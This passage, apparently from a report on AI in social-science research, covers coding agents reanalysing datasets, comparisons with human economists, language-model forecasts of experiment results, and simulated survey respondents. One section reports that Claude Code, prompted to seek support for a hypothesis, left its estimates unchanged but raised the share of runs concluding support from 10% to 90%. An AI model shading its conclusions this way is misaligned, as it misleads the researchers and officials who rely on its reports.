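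The agents also sometimes worked with existing code in languages such as R, which is popular with statisticians. Translating it into Python first led to fewer crashes, but the translation sometimes lost information and produced incorrect results without raising an error.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well be better at searching. But part of the difficulty is getting access to data, which doesn't depend on the model. If a regulator releases hospital accident records only to people who apply for them, somebody has to apply and wait.

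### One question, one dataset, many analysts

A published paper reports one way of analysing its data, though its authors could reasonably have chosen others. They might have left out very small hospitals, started a year later or counted only serious accidents. Ten such yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 different analyses. In a many-analyst study, many teams use the same data to answer the same question, which shows how far the answer depends on who does the analysis.

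In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025), 146 teams estimated how Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected full-time work. DACA is an American programme that gives some immigrants who arrived illegally as children temporary protection from deportation and permission to work. Each team did the task three times. In the first round, they could design the study almost however they liked. In the second, they had to follow a set research design but still prepared the data themselves. In the third, they received both the design and cleaned data.

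The researchers compared the teams' estimates using the interquartile range, the distance covered by the middle half of the estimates. In the first round it was 3.1 percentage points, with some estimates far outside the middle half. In the second round it rose slightly, to 4.0 points, even though a fixed research design would be expected to bring the teams closer together.

Serafin Grundl, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, later gave the same three tasks to three AI agents: Codex running GPT-5.4, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Grundl ran each agent many times, since the same model can make different choices on each attempt. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the agents and the human teams generally had similar median estimates. The agents' estimates varied a good deal from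 run to run, but extreme answers were more common among the humans. *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), published by RM Compare, a company that sells assessment software, adds that repeated runs of one model sometimes produced estimates with opposite signs. Once Grundl prescribed the framework, though, the agents built very similar datasets and their estimates moved closer together.

A typical run therefore reached about the same answer as a typical team of economists. A ministry that pays for only one analysis would also care about the rarer extreme estimates, because it can't tell whether its own result is an outlier. But nobody knows the true effect of DACA on full-time work, so we can't tell from the comparison which estimates were most accurate.

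The models may also have seen the human results. Huntington-Klein and Portner's paper came out in February 2025, and Kohler and colleagues give August 2025 as the training cutoff for all three of Grundl's models. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues give earlier dates for two of them, though their date for Claude is still after February. Having seen the paper could make some estimates look more plausible to an agent and so influence which analysis it reported, though the agent would still have to write its own code.

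Grundl then held a tournament. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, acted as reviewers. Each compared the same 300 groups of four submissions, made up of one from a human team and one from each agent, and ranked the code and write-ups from best to worst. All three reviewers produced the same average ranking:

1. Codex with GPT-5.4
2. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex
3. Claude Code with Opus 4.6
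4. Human researchers

Simple favouritism can't explain the order, although two of the reviewers were judging work by their own model. Opus 4.6 placed its own submissions below both of Codex's, and Gemini, which had no entry, agreed with the other reviewers.

The language models that reviewed the submissions might have ranked the agents' work highly because they share the agents' taste. The reviewers followed a detailed template and considered such things as assumptions and robustness checks, which are extra analyses that show whether a result holds when the method changes. If language models like long reports with many such checks, and also tend to write them, they will rank one another's work highly whether or not the estimates are better. The ranking is fair evidence that the agents' submissions look more thorough to a careful reader with a checklist, but not that their estimates are more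 accurate. To test whether the preference is peculiar to models, economists could rank the submissions without knowing which came from AI. To test accuracy, a researcher could create artificial data with a known effect and see who recovers it.

### Do coding agents make research more uniform?

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March had adopted coding agents in their work. If most of the others follow, and nearly all of them use one of two or three products, a whole field could start making the same choices without anyone deciding on them.

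Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues looked for signs of this using an earlier many-analyst study, where 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same question and data, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams. The human teams had tried about 16 statistical models each on average, while Codex tried 18 per run and Claude Code tried 53. Codex's methods were about as varied as the humans', and neither agent built a model that exactly matched a human one.

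Both agents mostly reached the same answer as the human teams. In all three groups, the most common result was an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the agents could search the web, and the human results had been public for years, so some of this agreement may not be independent.

Codex's choice of methods still showed signs of uniformity. It used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each of them in 70% of its runs. A field that relied on Codex alone would have lost a standard method, even though Codex's overall diversity score looked good.

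The survey asked about the government's responsibility for jobs, unemployment, income differences, old age, housing and health. An analyst can study each answer separately or combine several into one scale. The human teams combined them in various ways, depending on their theories of what support for social policy means. Both agents seem to have used a more uniform set of questions. The combined scale was the only outcome on which both agents' estimates differed clearly from the human ones, and they differed in the same direction. The agents' choice may be sensible, but comparing only Claude Code with Codex would not have revealed that there was a choice to question.

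The agents' estimates were harder to bias than their conclusions. In the original study, human researchers' views on immigration were associated with the methods they chose and the conclusions they reported. When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration view, they changed their methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions stayed about the same. More directly telling Claude Code to look for support for the hypothesis also left its estimates almost unchanged. But the share of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%, a change that checking the estimates alone would not have revealed. This happened mainly because the agent stopped applying a fixed rule for interpreting the estimates.

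### Agreement and accuracy

Close agreement between analysts is reassuring only if they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose that requiring hospitals to report accidents prevents 4 accidents per 10,000 patients. Five agents analyse the data, and all of them measure accidents by counting reports, a natural choice because the reports are in the file. But the requirement will raise the number of reports even while the number of accidents falls. Five human teams use a mixture of reports, death records and insurance claims, and make various mistakes of their own.

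| | Estimated change in accidents per 10,000 patients | Average estimate | Gap between lowest and highest | Average distance from the truth (−4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | +2.8, +2.9, +3.0, +3.1, +3.2 | +3.0 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Human teams | −9, −7, −5, −2, +2 | −4.2 | 11 | 3.4 |

The agents agree almost perfectly that the rule causes accidents. The human teams disagree wildly, but their average is nearly right, and even a human team picked at random would on average be closer to the truth than an agent. Statisticians describe this with a formula:

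average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The agents have a bias of 7 and a variance of 0.02, so their average squared error is 49.02. The human teams have a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 14.96, so theirs is 15. Averaging more runs reduces the error from variance but leaves the bias unchanged. If a hundred more agents counted reports, the average estimate would stay near +3, and people would only become more confident in that wrong answer.

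The example would favour the agents if their shared choice had been a good one. Human teams can share mistakes too, especially if they all learned from the same textbook. Wide disagreement is also a risk, since a minister who happened to hire the team that found +2 would be misled as well. But as RM Compare points out, when everyone's framework contains a mistaken assumption, a correct outlier is more likely to appear among analysts who disagree widely.

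The size of the scatter can't show whether a group is right, because results can agree just as closely when everyone makes the same mistake as when everyone makes the same correct choice. In the hospital example, running the same agent again would not help, and a rival company's agent might well count reports too. Somebody would have to compare the reports with a record that the rule doesn't affect, such as deaths, and notice that the two were moving in opposite directions.

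## Predicting the results of social experiments

Reanalysis requires existing data, but a ministry often needs an answer before anyone has collected any. An experiment to test whether a promise of anonymity would make engineers report more accidents might take a year and much of the ministry's research budget. If a language model could predict the result, the ministry could try fifty versions of the promise in an afternoon and pay for an experiment on only the best few.

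The main test of this idea is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments used nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had filed a plan before collecting data. They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the results describe a system several generations behind those now in use.

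### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

A survey experiment shows different texts to randomly chosen groups and then asks everyone the same questions. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, explains that the researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the experimental messages and the survey questions, and asked it to estimate how those people would respond.

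For the anonymity promise, the profile might describe a 52-year-old woman in Ohio who has a college degree and votes Republican. The model then reads the notice that one group of participants saw, which contains the promise, and the survey question: on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely would you be to report an accident at work? It estimates her answer. The researchers repeat this with many profiles that together resemble the American population, and do it all again with a notice that leaves the promise out. The prediction is the difference between the two averages:

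predicted effect = average simulated answer with the promise − average simulated answer without it

If the two groups average 61 and 55, the model predicts an effect of 6 points. This prediction can be right even if the individual answers are wrong, because an error that is the same in both groups cancels out. A model that makes everybody ten points too willing to report accidents will still predict 6. A model can also get individual answers roughly right and the effect wrong, so whether simulated people resemble real ones is a separate question from whether the model predicts effects correctly.

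Ashokkumar and colleagues found a strong correlation between the predicted and measured effects. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. In the published study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. Its predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

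The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. In the working paper it was 0.90 for these studies, slightly above the overall figure. So GPT-4 wasn't just repeating results from its training data, which might have included some of the other experiments.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, such as twenty messages encouraging vaccination, usually against a single outcome. The correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters but lower than in the earlier test, perhaps partly because the treatments in a megastudy are so alike. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a forecaster can do well by noticing that people change their minds easily about an obscure regulation and hardly at all about abortion. That knowledge doesn't help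 a forecaster choose between twenty vaccination messages. A ministry's choice between versions of a promise is much more like the megastudy.

### What a high correlation can hide

A smaller study shows how much the correlation between forecasts and results depends on which effects are included. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment on how people judge men and women who get angry at work. Its 7,665 participants, from 23 countries, rated a colleague on six characteristics, including warmth, competence and dominance. The experiment produced 24 effects, which were unpublished when the models made their forecasts.

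The average of 50 GPT-4 forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, and the average forecast of 119 researchers at 0.87. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07. Averaging helped the researchers more than it helped GPT-4, since the median correlation for a single forecast was 0.67 among the researchers and 0.79 for GPT-4. A ministry that can consult only one expert might therefore get a better forecast from the model.

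However, the experiment was about gender, which made very little difference. The high correlations came mostly from knowing how anger affects the six characteristics, for example that it makes people seem less warm and more assertive. The researchers scored 0.87 even though they had expected considerably more bias against angry women than the experiment found.

Lippert and colleagues also collected forecasts from university volunteers. Before getting any help from a chatbot, one group of 107 predicted well which effects would be larger, with a pooled correlation of 0.92, higher than the researchers'. But the group was poor at predicting how large the effects would be. Its average squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the researchers.

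### Five briefings and a cost test

GPT-4 had a similar weakness in the *Nature* study. It systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. Suppose a regulator has five versions of a briefing that encourages engineers to report accidents, and can use only one. Briefing all 10,000 engineers costs $300,000, and the regulator values each additional report at $1,000. The briefing must therefore produce 300 extra reports to pay for itself, an effect of 3 percentage points.

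| Briefing | True effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) | True gain or loss | Predicted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | −$260,000 | −$220,000 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | −$220,000 | −$140,000 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.4 | −$180,000 | −$60,000 |
| D | 1.6 | 3.2 | −$140,000 | +$20,000 |
| E | 2.0 | 4.0 | −$100,000 | +$100,000 |

The predicted order is right and the correlation is 1. The regulator chooses E and expects to come out $100,000 ahead, but it ends up $100,000 behind and should not have bought any of the briefings.

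An analyst who knew that the predictions were twice too large on average could correct the average by halving them all. Individual predictions could still be wrong, because some might have been four times too large and others about right. To learn the correct factor for a new kind of message, somebody would have to test a few such messages on people.

Researchers who plan experiments using inflated predictions will also recruit too few participants. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a team that plans for an effect of 4 points when the true effect is 2 will recruit a quarter of the people it needs, and may well conclude that an effective message does nothing.

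For other purposes, it is enough to rank the options correctly. A researcher with money to test three messages out of thirty mainly needs to know which three look strongest. In Miller (2025), *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Hewitt recommends this kind of use and says he would simulate an experiment on climate attitudes or trust in vaccines before running it. Ranking is also enough for some harmful purposes. Bickley notes that GPT-4 may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but could still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set. Forecasts that combined the model's predictions with people's were more accurate than either alone, which suggests the two make partly different mistakes.

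### What newer models achieve

Hewitt told Miller that newer models are harder to test because they have read more of the recent studies and many can search the web. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) addressed this by using only papers whose results first appeared in 2026, after each model's reported cutoff, and giving the models no web access. Six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, read the plans that economists had registered before their studies and forecast the size of each effect directly, without simulating people.

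For GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six, this left 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies from person to person, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes. For example, if 22% of engineers report accidents, the standard deviation is about 0.41, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations would be about 2.2 percentage points.

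That is a small error by the standards of social science. In the briefing example, though, the best version has a true effect of 2 points and needs 3, so an error of 2.2 points could easily make it look worth buying. (Some of the measured error comes from random variation in the trials' own results, so the forecasts are a little better than the figure suggests.)

Many effects in economics are close to zero, so a forecaster can get small errors by always predicting a small effect. Vivalt therefore compared the models with simple rules. On the same papers, always predicting zero gave an average squared error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. Astra's error was 0.021, about 39% below the better rule. Vivalt did not ask economists to forecast the same effects, so the study doesn't show whether the models beat experts.

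Forecasts from the newer models also no longer seem to be much too large. A line fitted through the forecasts and results had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models, where 1 would mean perfectly sized forecasts. The forecasting method and the experiments both differed from those in the *Nature* study, so better models may not be the whole explanation. Among the models Vivalt tested, most of the improvement came early. Average squared error on these papers fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.023 for Opus 4.6, and later releases barely improved on that.

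Each model also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. An agency could therefore spend its research budget on the questions with the widest ranges.

The test questions may have been easier than those a ministry would ask. Vivalt extracted 14,103 possible questions from the registered plans, but the main sample included only 1,459, mostly because the others had no clearly matching number in the finished paper. Studies with longer descriptions also tended to be easier to forecast, so a ministry with half a page of notes on a possible scheme should expect larger errors.

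### Field experiments and foreign-policy groups

A field experiment measures what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they take a job or give to charity. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, took 276 of them from leading economics journals. For each of 1,261 conclusions, such as "housing vouchers reduce employment", a Claude model wrote a reversed version and a version that said there was no relationship. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read a description of the experiment and chose the correct version from the three 78% of the time.

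Random guessing would score 33%, which is too low a baseline. Economists usually test schemes that they expect to work, and journals favor effects over null results, so someone who always guessed that the scheme worked as intended would probably score well above a third. The test also doesn't measure whether predictions of effect size are accurate, because Chen and colleagues removed exact numbers from the conclusions that had them.

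GPT-4o answered each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Repeating a question therefore does little to expose an error, because the model will usually give the same wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the model struggled with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is weak. No topic had a clear effect on accuracy by itself, though in some versions of the test the combination of topic and tone did. With the simplest prompt, for example, GPT-4o was more accurate on positive conclusions about ethnicity than on negative ones, and the reverse was true for ethical dilemmas. With the step-by-step prompt that produced the 78%, neither pattern was statistically significant, and topic and tone together accounted for less than 2% of the variation in accuracy. A ministry therefore couldn't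 use these topics to tell which predictions to distrust.

Remembering results from its training data could also have helped GPT-4o. Its accuracy was highest on papers published in 2024, after its training cutoff, which reassured Chen and colleagues. But economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so the model could have seen many of the 2024 results in drafts.

Policymakers often make decisions in meetings, and Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate these too in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They used a 2022 study in which people made foreign-policy judgements alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where advisers spoke and a leader decided. The study tested three well-known biases: taking more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, reading hostile intent into a harmful event, and disliking a proposal because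 an adversary made it. Zhu and colleagues replaced each participant with a GPT-4o agent that had a personal profile, and let the agents discuss the problem in a simulated chatroom.

For people deciding alone, the simulation got all three results right, including one with no clear effect. For groups, it matched the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons, and both direction and statistical significance in four. With only six comparisons, guessing the direction at random would do at least as well about 11% of the time. The original study was also published before GPT-4o's cutoff, and textbooks have described the first bias for decades.

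The predicted effect sizes were again unreliable. Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulated participants could still improve the estimates from a small human sample. With a quarter of the human data from the individual experiments, adding the simulated answers reduced the average error in the estimated effect from 0.086 to 0.085.

The simulation was even worse at predicting who would respond most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 possible differences, such as whether a bias was stronger in one kind of person than in another. The human and simulated results matched on 91 of them, but only because neither showed a clear difference. The simulation missed all six clear differences in the human data and produced eleven that the human data did not support. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, describes a similar weakness in an earlier study, in which GPT-4 reproduced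 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A ministry would need to predict an interaction if it wanted to know whether a promise of anonymity works on junior engineers but not on their managers.

### Beyond American surveys

Most of the evidence from the *Nature* study concerns what Americans say after reading a text. People's actions are harder to predict. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and four smaller open models to simulate the participants in two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. They checked the trials' outcomes against official vaccination records.

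In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the part of the sample reserved for testing. The four open models, after further training on related trials and surveys, predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, but that is the figure in the published paper, which suggests that the model may have memorized the result.

Batistoni and colleagues then trained the open models on a pilot, a fifth of the trial's own data. The predictions became much steadier, but mostly because the models copied the pilot. In the pilot, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models trained on the pilot alone predicted between 1.6 and 2.8. Across the five Swedish treatments, their typical error was between 2.3 and 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast that no treatment would have any effect. Trials of this size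 are too noisy to show whether a model has learned anything about the effects.

Training on past experiments may work better when the new experiment resembles them. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, improved simulations by training models on individual participants' responses. Vivalt's results are also much more encouraging than those from the vaccination trials, and they include real behaviour such as purchases in a shop. Vivalt used far stronger models, which forecast effects directly from a detailed plan. Good and bad forecasts could also average out over 21 to 36 papers, which is little help to an official planning a single trial. A useful next test would be to have GPT-6 Astra or a similar model forecast the results of vaccination trials that it could not have read about.

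For other countries, the largest test is Li and Ji (2026), *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. It covers 59,508 people in 62 countries, in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change. Three small models, all from 2025 or earlier, missed the true effects by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Two simple regressions missed by about 4.4 points, but they had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers.

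The errors were larger for action than for belief or policy support. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with doing something about it (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39. The model seems to have greatly overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on belief generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action moved in no consistent direction.

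Even an excellent forecast of an experiment can leave out most of what a minister wants to know about a law. In survey experiments, researchers usually question people minutes after they read a message, when its influence is strongest. An engineer who feels reassured on reading a promise of anonymity may have forgotten it months later, when something goes wrong.

Institutions also react to a law, and an experiment on individuals leaves those reactions out. Once the reporting law is in force, company lawyers may tell staff to clear every report with them first, and insurers may ask to see the reports. If a newspaper identifies the first engineer to use the scheme, the promise will be worth much less to the second. None of this happens when a few thousand people read a notice on a screen, so the experiment can't be used to score predictions of these reactions. Of the 39 papers from which Vivalt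 drew the forecasting questions, 37 used some form of random assignment. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. These two are the closest to legislation, but they are too few to show how well a model can forecast a law's effects.

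## Simulating survey respondents

Errors that cancel out in a simulated experiment remain in a simulated survey, which has no second group to subtract. If simulated engineers trust the regulator ten points too much, the ministry's estimate will be ten points too high.

To make a silicon sample, researchers give a model the same kind of profiles as in a simulated experiment, often copied from real survey respondents, and the model fills in the questionnaire as each person. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for 2,012 people in Singapore. Each profile gave 14 details, including age, job, religion and home language. The researchers ran every profile 30 times and compared the results with the real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs.

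A silicon sample can go wrong in four ways. The average answer may be wrong, or the answers may vary too little from person to person. The sample may misrepresent how groups such as the young and the old differ. And a simulated person may give a combination of answers that hardly any real person would give.

The method dates from 2023, when Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate American voters. According to *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated voters gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the 2012 presidential vote, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. Bisbee and colleagues published the first major critique in 2024. They found that the simulated averages were tolerable, but the answers varied too little, and analyses of who held which opinion often led to different conclusions from those based on real people. Researchers still use the method,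 including for AI policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's national AI strategy.

### Averages, spread and groups

Across 27 questions on immigration and ethics, the average answer in Lam and colleagues' silicon sample of Singaporeans missed the real one by about 0.4 standard deviations. The sample did much worse at reproducing the spread of answers, with a standard deviation less than a quarter of the real one. On eight questions, all the simulated respondents gave the same answer. Real Singaporeans rated benefit fraud at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), while the simulated ones all rated it at 1, which would lead a ministry to conclude that nobody tolerates it.

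Ma and colleagues studied differences between groups by comparing the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans with those of people simulated by three models from early 2025. The simulated people liked too many kinds of music. They also showed outdated links between class and taste, and their differences by gender and race were caricatures of the real ones. National differences may be no easier to simulate. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested 42 questions in 30 European countries and found that averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries estimated a country's opinion better than the language model did.

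### How one person's answers fit together

Suppose a government wants to combine a duty to report AI accidents with a levy on AI companies to pay for the regulator. In a survey, 60% of people support the duty and 50% support the levy. Each column below matches both figures.

| | Real people | Simulated, answers unrelated | Simulated, answers too consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support both | 40% | 30% | 50% |
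| Support only the duty | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Support only the levy | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Support neither | 30% | 20% | 40% |

If only people who like both parts will back the package, its true support is 40%, but one silicon sample puts it at 30% and the other at 50%. Checking the questions one at a time would not reveal either error.

A minister who only wants to know how many people support the duty can ignore this problem. It matters when a government is considering packages of policies or trade-offs, or wants to know whether the people who oppose a law also distrust the regulator, or whether the same households would lose from several reforms at once. It also matters when a government wants to divide the public into groups and write to each one differently.

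Both kinds of error occurred in Singapore, where the simulated answers on immigration were too weakly related to each other and those on ethics were too strongly related. Most studies give the model one question or a small block of questions at a time and clear its memory in between. This may affect how the answers relate to each other, because the model can't see its earlier ones. Lam and colleagues compared this method with giving the model a respondent's whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The single prompt halved the cost of the whole project, from about $604 to $302, and reproduced the pattern of relations somewhat better. For immigration, the correlation between the simulated pattern and the real one rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is still poor.

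Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whole people instead of pairs of answers. They took 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and another 100 from a 2024 survey of American voters. Six models played respondents with given characteristics, such as women in their thirties. For each such group, the researchers compared 100 simulated people with 100 real ones. They found each real person's closest match among the simulated people, and measured how far apart the two sets of answers were. Real people differ from one another too, so the researchers divided by the distance to the closest other real person:

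coverage gap = distance to the closest simulated person / distance to the closest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the score reflects the people the sample represents worst. A score of 1 means the silicon sample is as good as a second sample of real people, and higher scores are worse.

| Source of the comparison sample | World Values Survey | Voter survey |
|---|---|---|
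| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of answer rates and links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately at the real rates | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six, after correcting the answer rates for each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The people in the third row were generated at random, and each person's answers are related only through what the group shares. They still resembled the real respondents better than any language model's simulated people did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because the statistical methods learned from the same people they were tested on. But correcting the language models' answer rates gave them much the same information, and they still did worse than the simple model of pairs.

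The models failed in different ways. Some produced people whose answers clustered around a typical set, and others produced combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the survey. Simulating more people improved the scores only slowly. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Most of the six models were small. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the separately drawn answers on the voter survey, but no language model matched the model of pairs under any setting.

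Training can narrow the gap. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained one model to predict how often people choose each answer and another, on complete questionnaires, to learn which answers go together. They then weighted the second model's simulated people so that the answer rates matched the first model's predictions. They tested the result with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, which usually lies between 0 and 1. On new groups of questions from a European survey, the average error in alpha fell from 0.51 for an untrained model to 0.08. The error was the same when the countries were also new, so a ministry might be able to train on foreign data. The method still requires complete questionnaires from real people, though 1,000 were enough for a similar result.

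### Simulating particular people

It is hard to predict people's opinions from only their age and job, so giving a model a richer description might help. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and asked them to predict the same voter's answers to 14 others (from the same survey, despite the title). The best model was right 52% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 47%, and the prompt included how common each answer was, so the voter's own answers added only about five points. A conventional statistical program trained on about 960 other voters scored 58%.

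The models did worst at predicting voters' views on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. They placed voters correctly on the 11-point scale 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the statistical program. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject. Independence or unification is the central question in Taiwanese politics, and accurate predictions of opinions on health care don't show whether a model will get it right.

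The most detailed descriptions come from interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on topics from their childhoods to their views on current issues. Participants also answered surveys. In the latest version of the study, the researchers removed the questions they were testing from each participant's interview and survey answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then read what remained and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that participant.

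With only demographic details, the model gave the participant's own answer 60.4% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). Interviews raised this to 69.4%, and interviews and surveys together to 72.8%. When participants answered again two weeks later, 79.5% of their own answers were the same. An earlier version of the study became known for agents that were "85% as accurate" as the participants themselves. That figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency. On this scale, always choosing the most common answer would score about 75%.

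The richer material also improved the sample as a whole:

| | Demographic details only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the mean answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average strength of correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

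Each error fell by roughly half. But the simulated public was still more ideological and more consistent than the real one, which would make a country look more polarised than it is. The interviews also did not improve the model's predictions of how people play economic games for real money. Its average error there was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what it would have been if the model had predicted the average choice for everybody.

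*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. A digital twin is a model that is given a detailed record of one real person and answers as that person. The researchers built their twins on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave each one a person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put the same new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic details and 0.734 for one given no information about the person. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 94% of the outcomes. The researchers estimated that averaging all the twins' answers to a question was about as informative as asking ten real people.

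Park and colleagues may have got better results because they used a much newer model and asked conventional questions about attitudes, which a person's other attitudes help to predict. Peng and colleagues asked about topics as varied as creativity and streaming habits. They got no improvement from newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the kind of question probably matters a good deal.

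Some of the twins' errors bear directly on AI policy. Compared with the answers of their human counterparts, the twins' answers showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and more support for government regulation of hidden fees, and they rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They also showed more knowledge and better reasoning, and were more accurate for people with high incomes and more education. A government that used twins to gauge opinion on AI in recruitment would overestimate how well informed the public is and how comfortable it is with algorithms.

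### Whether one success justifies the next use

A ministry whose silicon sample closely matched a real survey about hospital regulation might then trust the same method to ask about AI regulation, with no real respondents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate". Its supporters hope to study people who are hard to recruit, ask more questions than a real respondent would answer, or survey the public of the past. They can also point out that researchers in every field rely on instruments that somebody tested elsewhere.

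Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploration, such as trying out a questionnaire, but not for establishing what people think. They say simulated answers can safely replace real ones only under two conditions. The test questions must not have leaked into the model's training data, which outsiders can rarely check because companies seldom publish that data. And the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the study compares. Suppose a model overstates support for a law by 5 points among the young and understates it by 5 among the old. If the groups are equally large, the estimate of overall support is correct, but the difference between the groups is off by 10 points. To rule this out, the ministry would have to put the new questions to real people, which would make the simulation largely unnecessary.

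Peng and colleagues' results support this caution. Their twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment that was probably covered in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. Jessica Hullman argues in a blog post that models may do well at filling in missing survey answers, but that nobody should expect them to do as well in new situations. Much of AI policy involves new situations, because it concerns products and laws that people have not yet encountered.

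The alternative is to keep the real survey and use simulated answers only to sharpen its result. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the ministry surveys a random sample of engineers, has the model predict the answers of those same engineers, and then has it predict the answers of a much larger group from the same population:

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average for the large group − simulated average for the surveyed engineers)

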